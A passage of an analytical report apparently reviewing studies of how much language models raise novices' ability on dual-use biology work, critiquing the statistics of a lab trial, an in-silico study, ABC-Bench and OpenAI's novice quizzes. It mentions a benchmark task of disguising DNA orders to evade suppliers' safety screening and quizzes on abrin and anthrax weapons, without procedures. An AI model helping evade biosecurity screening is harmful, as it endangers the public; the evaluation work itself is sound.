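| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

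None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and people with models succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%), but the team did not correct for multiple comparisons.

People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the model group got that far. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

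### What so low a completion rate can rule out

Nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could detect only a very large effect on completion. Five of them were in the internet group, so at least 13 people in the model group would have had to finish for the difference to be significant. That is 17% of the model group, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

The team had expected many more successes and sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. The results rule out a gain that large, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 6.9 points, but a doubling from a low starting rate remains possible. Hong and colleagues estimate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.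 A doubling would matter for risk because twice as many of the people who tried would succeed.

The team combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different effects are, given the results and some starting assumptions. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is better treated as a reason for a larger trial than as a finding.

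The estimate is also for one task, and a real project has many. If three tasks were independent and a model made success at each 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. But for the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Still, the gain over a longer project could exceed the limit on the gain per task.

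The trial may understate what a persistent novice could do, because participants had at most 156 hours and could not study at home. Persistent novices were the main worry of the experts who reviewed ChatGPT agent. However, the team supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even the participants who finished did not show that they could run such a project alone.

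### Where the novices got stuck

The trial partly supports OpenAI's argument that o1 could not replace hands-on skills, since most novices failed even with much stronger models. But manual technique was not the only obstacle, because more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People usually learn these skills from a mentor.

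More than 80% of each group failed at cloning, which requires choosing the right pieces of DNA and the right reagents. The team had assumed that models would raise the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%, but the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. People who used them requested their first materials sooner, but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

How people used the models may matter as much as the models' knowledge. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a failed experiment. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video, unlike a chatbot's text, shows how to hold a tool. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced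 that models would have helped.

o3, which was available throughout the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on SecureBio's virology test. A model can therefore beat nearly all specialists on written questions without clearly improving novices' lab work.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had very different results. The researchers, many of them from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English and psychology, answered the question-based tests over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, each either with models or with only the internet. The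 models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so they were largely the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while experts without models scored 31.0%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was molecular biology, where the novices scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%.

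Zhang and colleagues also describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tests, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, and they grow faster than the success rate. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high.

There are good reasons to think the gain is real but the comparison with experts favors the novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The sample was also small. Two people answered each of the 40 human pathogen questions. If that means about 40 answers in each condition, the novices' 41.3% has a margin of error of about 15 points, which is wide enough to include the experts' 31.0% but far too narrow to include 10.4%. All these answers came from the same ten people, and some participants in the study had experience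 testing language models or writing prompts for them.

A large gain was also more likely because SecureBio had screened out questions that a web search could answer, which put the novices with only the internet at a disadvantage. On virology, those novices did no better than someone guessing blindly at the shortest questions. Real laboratory work includes many problems that a web search can solve, so the same model would add less there.

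On one coding task, models made no clear difference, probably because everyone had received a scientific paper containing most of what they needed. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice what novices scored with models. Righetti had suspected the opposite with GPT-4o, that people using the model would do better than the model alone. Depending on the task, a model's score like those in the cards could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a person could do with the model.

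### ABC-Bench and its experts

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools over many steps. The study included no novices, but it provides an example of a better-documented expert baseline. The experts had doctorates in biology or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. They worked 175 hours in total.

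The three tasks were to design pieces of DNA that fit together, disguise DNA orders to get past suppliers' safety screening, and write code for a liquid-handling robot. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Task | Experts | Mean expert score | Model scores | Models without a score because of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | None of eight |
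| Evading screening | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | Four of eight |
| Programming the robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | None of eight |

Liu and colleagues report that every agent beat the median expert on every task, but only four of the eight models have a score on the screening task. GPT-5.4, the only OpenAI model of the eight, refused that task every time.

The median expert was also very easy to beat. On the DNA design task, one model scored 0.75 and ranked at the 58th percentile of the experts, while another scored 0.76 and ranked at the 92nd, so four of the 12 experts must have scored about 0.75. A perfect score also ranked only at the 92nd percentile, so one expert must have matched it. Those five scores add up to about 4, which is the total for all 12 experts given their mean of 0.33. The other seven must have scored almost nothing, so an agent could beat the median expert with almost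 any score above zero.

This does not mean that seven biologists were unable to design DNA, since some made mistakes in biology and others in programming. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand, and that requiring code may have held people back. The choice of baseline also matters, as it does in OpenAI's cards. Claude Opus 4 (0.71) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.70) would have fallen short of an 80th percentile expert, who would score about 0.75.

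The researchers also tested one task in a real laboratory. They gave o4-mini the instructions from a commercial DNA assembly kit and photographs of the robot's deck, and a person loaded the model's code onto the robot. When the code failed to compile, the person gave the model the error message, and it consistently fixed the error in one attempt. All three experiments produced the correct DNA. However, so few trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40%, and the kit came with DNA and instructions known to work.

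Even so, the check is relevant to the argument about hands-on skill, because a robot did the precise liquid handling that a novice would otherwise have to learn. The model also did better in the laboratory than in simulation, apparently because it did not always check its own work until someone showed it an error. In most of OpenAI's tests, the model answers each question once and gets no such feedback.

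### The novice quizzes in the ChatGPT agent card

OpenAI ran one experiment with novices in this period, and reported it with the tests of ChatGPT agent's safeguards rather than with the expert comparisons. It had a contractor recruit people with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two 60-minute quizzes about making a biological weapon, one on abrin, a plant toxin, and one on anthrax. They could use search engines for both quizzes and ChatGPT agent for one.

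| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, and the results were not significant (p = 0.95 and p = 0.99). These results support OpenAI's conclusion that the agent had no large effect on the scores more than a non-significant result ordinarily would, because a one-sided p-value of 0.95 for an effect above the threshold is equivalent to one of 0.05 for an effect below it.

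The results do not rule out an effect from the agent. On the abrin quiz, people with the agent scored 5.8 points higher, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 15 points. Later in the card, OpenAI cited the test as showing that "novices were unable to gain significant uplift", a stronger claim than the results support.

The participants also used a pre-release version of the product, not the helpful-only model behind most of the biology scores, so the quizzes measured the model and its safeguards together. A low gain could result from the model's limited ability to help or from its refusals, and only the first would be evidence about whether the model itself had reached High.

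### Why the results differ

Low statistical power explains why the laboratory trial found no significant gain in completion, but it does not fully explain why the trial's effects were so much smaller than those in the computer-based study. Odds ratios allow a fairer comparison than percentages, because a baseline completion rate of 55% cannot quadruple. The odds ratios for the five laboratory tasks ranged from about 0.8 to 1.8, while the overall odds ratio in the computer-based study was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

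The models were too similar to explain this, so the tasks are the more likely cause. In the lab, novices had to describe each problem, judge the model's advice and carry it out, whereas on a written question they only had to submit an answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

The cloning results suggest that a model can do this kind of work well when researchers set it up carefully, yet still not help a novice. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 on ABC-Bench's DNA design task, where it had programming tools and precise instructions. People in the laboratory trial could use the same model, but the models they consulted still often gave them wrong sequences. The two tasks were not identical.

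That gap could shrink as models improve, or as people get better at using them. The newest models in the laboratory trial are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, and the newest that Zhang and colleagues name is Claude Opus 4. ABC-Bench includes models from 2026 but tests them without novices. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have therefore been compared with experts but not tested in either novice study. Repeating the laboratory trial with such models would require easier tasks, more time or several times as many people, because another handful of successes in each group would leave the same range of possible effects.
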